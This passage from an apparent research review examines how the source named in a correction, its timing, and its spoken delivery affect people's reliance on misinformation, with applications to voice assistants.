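Reliance on the retracted claim was about 0.8 points lower when the retraction came from a trustworthy source, while the source's expertise made almost no difference. Trustworthiness explained 14% of the variation in scores that other factors did not explain (ηp² = .14), which is conventionally considered a large effect. Retractions from untrustworthy sources did not work reliably better than no retraction, even when the source was an expert.

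One explanation is that people who question a retraction mostly suspect a cover-up rather than an honest mistake. If so, a reputation for reporting waiting times truthfully would help a correction from the passport office more than the office's knowledge of those times. However, the students' stated belief in the retraction did not vary reliably with its source, so a survey of belief would have missed the source's effect on their reasoning.

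The finding also didn't hold up in a second experiment, in which 68 students rated the credibility of each message as they read it. Retractions failed to reduce reliance on the false claim, whether they came from trustworthy or untrustworthy experts. Ecker and Antonio suspect that rating the messages made students sceptical of corrections in general. But believing a correction evidently isn't enough to stop people relying on the claim. Even when students rated a trustworthy source's retraction fully credible, reliance averaged 4.83, compared with 3.13 for reports that never contained the false claim.

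Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination against misinformation*, tested whether warning people beforehand makes them pay more attention to the source. They gave 137 people in Poland reports with retractions from three kinds of source. In a story about a footballer accused of doping, the player's manager had access to the facts but was not especially trustworthy. A popular sports commentator was trustworthy but had no inside knowledge, and the director of an anti-doping committee had both qualities.

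Half the participants first went through *inoculation*. They read a warning about misinformation, worked through a practice example, got feedback on how much the example had misled them, and learned how misinformation works. The table shows how much this reduced their reliance on the false claims in later reports.

| Source of the retraction | Effect of inoculation (ηp²) |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy and expert | .21 |
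| Trustworthy only | .04 |
| Expert only | Below .01, not significant |
| No false claim and no retraction | .06 |

The source of the retraction made no reliable difference without inoculation, which contradicts Ecker and Antonio's first experiment. After inoculation, a retraction from a source that was both trustworthy and expert reduced reliance on the false claim to about the same level as when the report never included it.

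The last row shows that inoculated people were less likely to give the false answer even when the report had never suggested it. Part of the change may therefore have been general caution, which is a reason to discount the small effect for sources that were only trustworthy. That caution was too small to explain the effect for sources with both qualities.

These results are discouraging for bare spoken attribution. Listeners usually get no training before they ask a question, and a few words such as "according to the passport office" may not make them think about whether the office is honest and well informed.

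### Learning about the source in time

In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, source credibility affected people even without inoculation, but only when they learned early how credible the sources were. In this 2026 experiment, 435 people recruited in Britain read the dead-fish report. One named reporter blamed the company, and another retracted the accusation. Each reporter was either a journalist who had shared accurate information or a blogger who had shared something false or misleading.

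Half the participants read a 30-word description of each reporter just before that reporter's statement. The rest saw only the name at first and read the description after answering nine questions about the situation. About 45 minutes after finishing the report, everyone rated their agreement with six statements that blamed the company.

| When people learned about the reporter | Reporter who made the claim | Reporter who retracted it |
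|---|---|---|
| Just before the statement | .14 | .12 |
| After the statement and the questions | Below .01 | Below .01 |

*Effect of the reporter's credibility on later reliance (ηp²)*

With early descriptions, people relied on the false claim more if a credible reporter had made it and less if a credible reporter had retracted it. The study's regression figures imply gaps of about 0.70 and 0.64 standard deviations between credible and less credible reporters. With late descriptions, neither reporter's credibility had a detectable effect.

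Learning about the reporters early made people's reliance on the false claim depend on who had spoken, just as Ben's belief depends on which site the assistant names. It did not reduce their reliance on average.

People who knew only a reporter's name initially agreed with the accusation about as much as those who knew it came from a credible journalist. Gaiser and Utz's listeners treated unattributed answers in much the same way. Naming an unfamiliar source may therefore make people no more cautious than naming none.

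The result favours the model-updating account. Everyone knew about both reporters well before the final questions, so people could have considered the reporters' credibility when they recalled the claim and its retraction. They apparently considered it only if they had known about it while forming their picture of the event. The researchers concede that people in the late groups may have failed to recall the descriptions.

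The "late" condition in this experiment came much later than the end of a spoken sentence. Someone who hears "Passports take six weeks, according to the passport office" has no time to reason from the figure before hearing the source. A source shown on a phone screen after the conversation is closer to the late condition, because the listener may already have used the figure to decide when to apply.

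The experiment also suggests a problem for an assistant that corrects itself, because its credibility affects how much users trust both the wrong answer and the correction. If the same figures applied, greater credibility would increase reliance on the wrong answer by 0.70 standard deviations, but it would also strengthen the correction, which would reduce that reliance by 0.64. The net change would be close to zero. Quoting the passport office could help, because the correction would then have a more credible source than the original answer. This is an extrapolation, since in the experiment the correction always came from a different reporter.

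### Discrediting the source of the false claim

Someone correcting a false claim can also attack its source. In the articles that Ecker and colleagues used, a health researcher said that a blood-pressure drug relieved menopause symptoms. A gynaecologist then said that the claim was false, that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's maker, or both.

Revealing the conflict of interest lowered reliance from 6.87 to 5.17, and correcting the claim directly lowered it to 4.62. Doing both lowered it to 4.17, nearly the same as the 4.11 for articles without the false claim. The statements revealing the conflict also included an instruction to disregard the claim, so they were partly corrections themselves.

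A second experiment, with 564 people, compared claims from individuals with claims from invented media outlets. This time the article either revealed a conflict of interest or said the source had a history of false claims.

| Article | Claim from a person | Claim from a media outlet |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 3.90 | 4.28 |
| False claim, source unchallenged | 6.63 | 6.71 |
| Conflict of interest revealed | 5.09 | 5.18 |
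| Poor track record revealed | 4.71 | 5.30 |

*Average reliance on the false claim, from 0 to 10*

Both kinds of criticism worked, but a poor track record hurt an outlet less (a drop of 1.41 points) than a person (1.92). People may expect an outlet that publishes a lot to make some mistakes. The difference matters for voice assistants, which mostly name organisations and websites.

The second row shows that a name alone can have little effect. Readers had never heard of the person or outlet behind the claim, so the name gave them no reason to doubt it. If an assistant says "That came from a travel forum", listeners have to supply the reason for doubt themselves. Saying "That came from one person's post on a travel forum" gives them part of that reason. However, readers answered the questions only a minute or so after reading, and the sleeper effect is a reason to expect some of the doubt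 to fade.

### A verdict before or after the claim

Fact-check labels give a verdict directly, so people don't have to work out what a source's reputation implies. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues tested the timing of such labels in *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021). Across two experiments, 2,683 people read 18 true and 18 false headlines and rated their accuracy. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside, some saw it just after giving their rating, and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

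Tags shown after the headline reduced misclassification a week later by 25.3%, and tags shown alongside it reduced it by 8.6%. Tags shown before the headline increased errors by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. Unlike most research on continued influence, this study measured discernment directly, and it showed that a one-word verdict can still help a week later.

Much of the advantage of a late tag came from true headlines. Tags shown after false headlines lowered belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.08 for tags shown alongside them, and this difference was not reliable. Tags raised belief in true headlines significantly more when shown afterwards than when shown before or alongside. The evidence for putting the verdict last is therefore weaker for debunking false claims than it appears from the overall figures.

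This seems to conflict with the dead-fish experiment, in which information worked only when it came first, but the two kinds of information have different uses. People use a description of a reporter to decide how much weight to give a statement, so they need it as they take the statement in. A verdict tells them whether the statement is true, and Brashier and colleagues suggest that people remember it better when it comes as feedback on a judgement they have just made.

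Someone listening to a voice assistant may not have judged the claim before hearing the verdict. A late verdict might then help less, unless the user had already stated a belief, as in "Passports take three weeks, don't they?"

### Corrections that people hear

*Listening to Misinformation while Driving* (Sanderson, Bowden and colleagues, 2023) tested conditions closer to everyday use of a voice assistant. Participants sat in a driving simulator and listened to corrections that repeated the false information. Some also did arithmetic while the correction played. The researchers varied the number of corrections and measured how far the false information still affected participants' reasoning.

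Corrections were less effective under the extra mental load, and a single correction had no effect. Several corrections worked better than one. These results suggest that a busy listener may miss the benefit of a correction, whoever it comes from. The experiment varied load and repetition but not the source, so it can't show whether a trusted name would have made the single correction work. A name might even add to the load, because the listener has to take it in too.

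Podcast listeners may hear a false claim long before anyone checks it. In *Everything We Hear*, Pathiyan Cherumanal, Gadiraju and Spina (2024) propose playing a short sound, such as alarm bells, to mark a passage that fact checkers dispute. They say that ways of tackling misinformation in audio are largely unexplored, and they outline an experiment that would place the sound before the passage, after it, at both ends or during it. Listeners might not understand the sound, and it could distract them from the content. It would also not identify who disputed the claim.

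Corrections are even harder in conversation, because a claim and the reply to it can be several turns apart. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026) argues that fact-checking systems built for written claims fail on spoken dialogue partly because they miss connections between turns. If a user makes three claims and an assistant says "No, that's wrong," the user may not know which one it rejected, and adding "according to Reuters" would not help.

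An assistant can correct a user in its own voice or by quoting someone else. If trustworthiness matters more than expertise, using its own voice may be the weaker choice. In the German surveys of Alexa and Google Assistant, people rated the companies much higher for competence than for likeability. Likeability isn't the same as honesty, but the pattern resembles an expert whom people don't quite trust, the least effective kind of corrector in Ecker and Antonio's first experiment. Quoting an outlet that the listener considers honest might work better, provided the listener attributes the correction to the outlet rather than the assistant.

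A direct test would give listeners the same false claim and then the same spoken correction, delivered in the assistant's own name, credited to an outlet they trust, or credited to one they distrust. It would ask them about the claim immediately and again some weeks later. To measure discernment, it would also need some corrections that are wrong, because a trusted name that makes every correction more persuasive would do harm when the assistant corrects something true.

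### Saying the false claim aloud

Many corrections repeat the claim they deny, as in "The claim that a research facility generated the Northern Lights is false." A listener may hear the claim but miss the denial, or may hear the whole sentence but later find the claim believable because it is familiar. Psychologists call the second outcome a *familiarity backfire effect* if people end up believing the claim more than they would have without the correction.

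There is little evidence for such backfire. It should be most likely when people first encounter a false claim in its correction, because all their familiarity with the claim then comes from the correction. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found backfire in one experiment, but it was clearly absent in the next. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found none in its first experiment or in its second, which tested people after a week's delay. Sanderson and colleagues' results also count against backfire, even though their participants were listening while driving, which should have made the correction harder to retain.

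The exception came when the study of standalone corrections used stories that made people sceptical of the correction. It found a backfire in people's open-ended answers, though not in their ratings. The researchers suggest that someone who distrusts local government might believe a claim more after a city spokesperson denies it, especially if the denial looks self-serving. Naming the source of a correction could therefore lead listeners who already distrust that source to believe the claim more.

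According to Wellons and Wahlheim (2025), people can end up with more accurate beliefs and memories if they read a reminder of a false statement, labelled as false, before they read the correct information. The label matters because readers then associate the statement with being false from the start.

Experiments on backfire mostly give people the whole correction, so they don't establish how risky it is to hear only half of it. Suppose a listener catches each part of a sentence 80% of the time (an invented figure) and that missing one part doesn't make them more likely to miss another. The chance of catching the claim but missing the verdict is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. If the assistant gives the verdict both before and after the claim, the listener has to miss it twice, and the chance falls to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 3%. Real lapses of attention often last longer than a phrase, so repeating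 the verdict would help less than this.

Naming a source can make a half-heard correction more misleading. Someone who hears "Full Fact" and the claim about the Northern Lights, but misses the word "false", gets the same kind of message Alexa gave users when it credited fact checkers with claims they had refuted. The listener may later remember that a fact checker confirmed the claim. An assistant that says "The Northern Lights are natural, according to Full Fact" avoids this, because the listener can miss any part of the sentence without hearing something false. But a listener who already believes the story about the research facility may not realise that the sentence contradicts it.

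## Can a spoken answer be built so that its source is noticed and used?

Besides changing the wording, a designer can have the assistant read out evidence, stress a source's name, describe the source, offer more detail or send a link to a phone. Each option takes the listener's time or attention, so it should improve people's judgment of claims and not merely feel helpful.

### Reading out a sentence of evidence

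In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) measured how well people judged an AI's spoken answers. Their system used Wikipedia to answer questions people had asked Google. Seven groups of 75 online workers heard or read the answers. Each worker accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them wrong. Workers gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

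One group heard only the answer, and a second also heard the system's confidence as a percentage. The other five groups got the answer, the confidence figure, the title of a Wikipedia article and some evidence from it.

| Evidence given with the answer | Channel | Correct decisions | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, answer only | Heard | 57.2% | 14 |
| None, confidence figure only | Heard | 68.1% | 36 |
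| One sentence | Heard | 75.6% | 51 |
| Condensed summary | Heard | 71.3% | 43 |
| Paragraph | Heard | 70.4% | 41 |
| One sentence | Read | 74.7% | 49 |
| Paragraph | Read | 77.6% | 55 |

*Discernment is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong ones, calculated from the correct decisions*

One sentence of evidence helped listeners about as much as readers. A paragraph worked well on a screen, but listeners did no reliably better with it than with the confidence figure alone. Spoken answers with one sentence of evidence lasted about 15 seconds, and those with a paragraph lasted 30 to 40. The condensed summary was as short as the single sentence but held more information, and it also didn't reliably beat the confidence figure. Fitting more information into the same time also seems to strain listeners.

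The experiment doesn't show that naming a source helps. All the evidence came from Wikipedia, so listeners couldn't use the publisher's name to decide which answers to doubt. González and colleagues also left out questions where the system was right but its evidence didn't support the answer, which probably made evidence look more useful than it is.

Evidence from a correctly named source could still mislead. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Anthony of Padua and read out a sentence about his birth name and religious order that didn't mention adoption. Plausible but irrelevant evidence like this accounted for 60% to 65% of people's errors.

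Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what helped them. In every group given a confidence figure or evidence, at least 80% of people called the responses helpful, and most of these groups gave similar ratings even though their results differed. Half the people who heard only the answer also found it helpful, although they did little better than chance. Preferences about confidence figures are also hard to interpret. Most people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* preferred percentages to labels such as "high" or "low", but several switched between ideas of what the AI's confidence meant during a single interview.

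### Stress, pauses and slower speech

In *Using Audio Transformations to Improve Comprehension in Voice Question Answering*, Chuklin, Severyn and colleagues (2019) looked for a spoken equivalent of bold type. They had synthetic voices from IBM and Google read Wikipedia text aloud, and altered only the words that answered a question, such as "Jimi Hendrix" when the question was which guitarist inspired Queen. Online workers rated how well the audio answered the question and typed the answer they had heard.

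| Change to the key words | How informative (0–4) | Typed answer correct (0–1) | Unwanted interruptions (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses before and after | +0.21 | +0.09 | +0.15* |
| Slower speech | +0.22 | +0.07 | +0.18* |
| Higher pitch | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.13* |
| Combined emphasis | +0.87* | +0.28* | +0.13* |

*Differences from unaltered speech in the Google voice; an asterisk marks p < .01*

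Only combined emphasis, which slowed the words and raised their pitch, reliably helped people find the answer. The IBM voice had no such setting, and none of the changes made to it reliably helped. Slowing the speech lowered listeners' ratings of pronunciation in both voices. Some of the interruptions came from a quirk in Google's software, which added a small pause around any altered words. *Prosody Modifications for Question-Answering in Voice-Only Settings* (2018), a longer version of the paper, adds that pauses in the Google voice helped when the key phrase was short but hurt when it was long.

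Pauses might suit a source's name, such as "the passport office", because these names are usually short. But Chuklin and colleagues stressed the answer rather than its source, and they measured whether people could find the answer, not whether they believed it or remembered its source. Stress makes some words stand out at the expense of others, so a listener who notices "passport office" may pay less attention to "six weeks".

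Emphasis can also make speech sound worse. *Controllable Emphasis with zero data for text-to-speech* (2023) reports that listeners could identify stressed words more easily, but audio quality and naturalness declined. Speech sounded 7.3% more natural when the word's length was adjusted within the speech model than when the sound was altered afterwards.

Ji and colleagues propose that an assistant slow down for controversial points to give listeners time to consider them, but they haven't tested this. They also cite research by Goodman and Mayhorn in which people were less likely to use an agent's information in a decision when the agent's voice was higher-pitched. Since listeners can hear some changes in pitch as doubt, raising the pitch on a trusted source's name might weaken the claim the name is meant to support.

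### A second voice or a sound

An assistant could read quoted words in a different voice. People infer where they learned something partly from how it sounded, so a second voice would give them an extra clue to the source. If all quotations shared one voice, it would only mark a claim as second-hand. Listeners would have to learn dozens of voices if each publisher had its own. In AI-generated podcasts with two hosts, a change of voice already means that the other host is speaking. Eerland and Zwaan also found that readers of written stories were worse at remembering who had made a remark if it was quoted directly, and a second voice might have to overcome the same disadvantage.

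A sound could identify the source without adding words to the answer. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues proposed warning sounds for false claims in podcasts, but reported no results. They prefer recognisable everyday sounds to abstract tones because people learn them more easily, and they advise against sounds derived from speech, which could interfere with the podcast. For a false passage about carpenter bees, they suggest distorted voices in a buzzing swarm. A passport office has no obvious sound, so an assistant would probably need an abstract tone, and listeners would have to learn what it meant.

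### Saying what kind of source it is

A source's name is useful only to people who recognise it. "According to Clearbrook", an invented company, would mean nothing to most listeners, but "according to a company that sells the product" gives them a reason for caution. People reading a screen can sometimes work out the kind of source themselves. In the experiment described in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), they could judge a source's authority from its web address. Listeners can't see the address, so they need the assistant to say what kind of source it is.

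The best evidence for describing a source just before its claim comes from the dead-fish experiment, in which readers relied less on a reporter's claim if they had just read a 30-word description revealing the reporter's poor record. Spoken at about 3.2 words a second, the pace of Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues' synthetic podcast clips, that description would take more than nine seconds. A five-word description such as "a company that sells it" would take less than two, but the experiment can't show whether it would have as much effect.

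### Saying that there is no source

Gaiser and Utz's listeners didn't rate an answer lower for lacking a source, so people may need the assistant to tell them when a source is missing. Łajewska and Balog's small study suggests that a written notice of this kind can shift trust towards better-supported answers.

A notice that an answer has no source takes few words, but it improves users' judgement only if unsourced answers are wrong more often than sourced ones. In the 2019 audit of Alexa, most replies named no source but nearly all relevant replies were accurate, so the notice would mostly have cast doubt on true answers.

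The notice may be wrong, for instance if the assistant missed a good source. *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* shows one way to measure the harm. It pairs written answers with explanations of their source, confidence and limitations, and deliberately makes some explanations inaccurate.

### Giving sources on request

González and colleagues suggest starting with a short answer and giving more evidence to people who ask for it. Among participants who got evidence and then left useful comments, 20% to 45% wanted more than one source, depending on the group.

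People may rarely ask, however. In the typed conversations that Biswas and Lin examined, users who had accepted one answer asked for support or confirmation in their next reply only 8.2% of the time. People who ask probably have doubts already, so this option does little for someone who confidently believes a false claim.

The assistant could prompt users to ask about a source. In *Guiding Oral Conversations*, Gohsen, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) studied how to nudge voice-assistant users towards asking about a topic. According to Ji and colleagues, explicitly suggesting a question worked best, and people reported about the same mental load with every method.

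Such suggestions need careful wording. Fetahu, Faustini and colleagues (2023), in *Follow-on Question Suggestion via Voice Hints for Voice Assistants*, found that simply joining several suggested questions made poor hints. People strongly preferred hints from a model that had learned to phrase them naturally. These studies measured what people ask and which hints they like, so they don't establish that hearing a source on request improves judgement.

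### One answer, three versions

Suppose a smart speaker gives this 40-word answer, in which the advice and figures are invented:

> A filter jug removes most of the limescale from tap water. The cartridge needs changing every four weeks, or every three if your water is very hard. A kettle filled from the jug should need descaling only about twice a year.

Each version below adds one sentence and leaves the rest unchanged.

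| Option | Added sentence | Position | Extra words | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the source | "This advice comes from Clearbrook, a company that sells filter cartridges." | Start | 11 | 3.4 seconds |
| Admit there is no source | "I couldn't find a source for this." | Start | 7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Offer the source | "Would you like to know where this comes from?" | End | 9 | 2.8 seconds |

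The description matters most for the advice to change the cartridge every four weeks, because Clearbrook earns more when people change cartridges often. The assistant could make room for the description by dropping the 14-word sentence about the kettle, which would leave the answer shorter than the original.

Offering the source saves almost nothing here. If a listener says yes, the assistant still has to speak the 11-word description. When a proportion *p* of listeners say yes:

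average extra words = 9 + 11*p*

If 8.2% of listeners said yes, the offer would average 9.9 words, only about one fewer than giving everyone the source, and nearly 92% would never learn that the advice came from a seller. If more than 18% said yes, the offer would take longer on average than giving the source every time. Offers make more sense for longer material, such as a second source or a paragraph of evidence.

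### Sending links to a screen

An assistant with access to a phone can send a link and keep the spoken answer short. In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, links helped people judge typed answers. But a link that the user doesn't open may only raise trust, as citations did for readers in Ding and colleagues' study. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine AI chat systems and concluded that current designs often reduce them to "static decorations" that do little to help people verify an answer.

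Some people distrust links altogether. *Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses* (Kang and Rau, 2025) compared 100 children aged 6 to 11, 100 younger adults aged 22 to 59 and 100 older adults aged 66 to 79 in a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a human secretly operates the system. The voice assistant's responses took seven forms that combined pictures, text and links.

Younger adults generally trusted every form. Older adults trusted pictures and text more than links, which they associated with online scams. Children had little trust in links, largely because their parents had warned them, and adding a link to text lowered their trust further. Kang and Rau measured trust, not accuracy, and being wary of links is often sensible. For people who won't open links, an assistant could display the source's name and the supporting sentence as plain text.

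### Combining audio with search results

In *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues gave 483 Americans both a page of search results and an AI-generated podcast on a disputed topic, such as gun control or whether obesity is a disease. About half saw the results first. Some podcasts favoured one side and others were balanced. The matching results pages all listed five results for each side, but the one-sided pages ranked the favoured side's results first.

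Wang and colleagues report that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more. The difference was tiny (0.10 standard deviations), and the coefficient behind it appears to describe attitudes before participants had heard or read anything. The order did not reliably affect how attitudes changed after either the podcast or the results. In both orders, about 41% of people ended with the attitude they started with.

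Everyone received both a podcast and search results, so the experiment can't show whether the combination works better than a podcast alone. It also measured attitudes, not discernment or memory for sources. Most participants (58%) preferred the combination, while 24% chose only the podcast and 19% only the search results. Participants said they could verify sources with the search results but not with the podcast, and that using both took more time. Wang and colleagues suggest putting links in podcast transcripts, as some platforms already do.

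### What the tests measured

The table sorts the options by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Option | Closest test | Heard or read | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence of evidence | González and colleagues | Both | Accuracy of judgement |
| Links | Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Read | Accuracy of judgement |
| Description of the source | Dead-fish experiment | Read | Reliance on a claim |
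| Stress on key words | Chuklin and colleagues | Heard | Finding the answer |
| Notice that there is no source | Łajewska and Balog | Read | Trust |
| Suggested question | Gohsen and colleagues | Heard | Getting people to ask |
| Podcast with search results | Wang and colleagues | Both | Attitudes and preference |

None of these results are about whether people remember the source. A designer who wants people to remember a month later that the cartridge advice came from a seller has to rely on research on source memory, which used other kinds of material.

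### When people can't use a screen

Some listeners can't easily use a link, so they need the source, and preferably some evidence, in the spoken answer. A driver can't safely open a link, and someone with only a smart speaker has nowhere to open it. A blind person may be able to have software read the page aloud, but finding one figure that way can take a long time. Ji and colleagues also mention people with low literacy, who may not be helped by a link to a written page.

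The right amount of evidence may differ between listeners. A blind person practised at listening might make good use of a paragraph that was too much for González and colleagues' online workers. A command such as "read me the passage" would let people choose whether to hear more, but they would still have to trust the assistant to read the right page accurately.

Drivers have less attention to spare. In Sanderson and colleagues' driving simulator, a single spoken correction had no effect, so one sentence about a source may not register in traffic. An assistant could save the source and mention it when the car is parked, but it would also have to repeat the claim, because "that came from a company that sells filter cartridges" means little to a driver who has forgotten the question.
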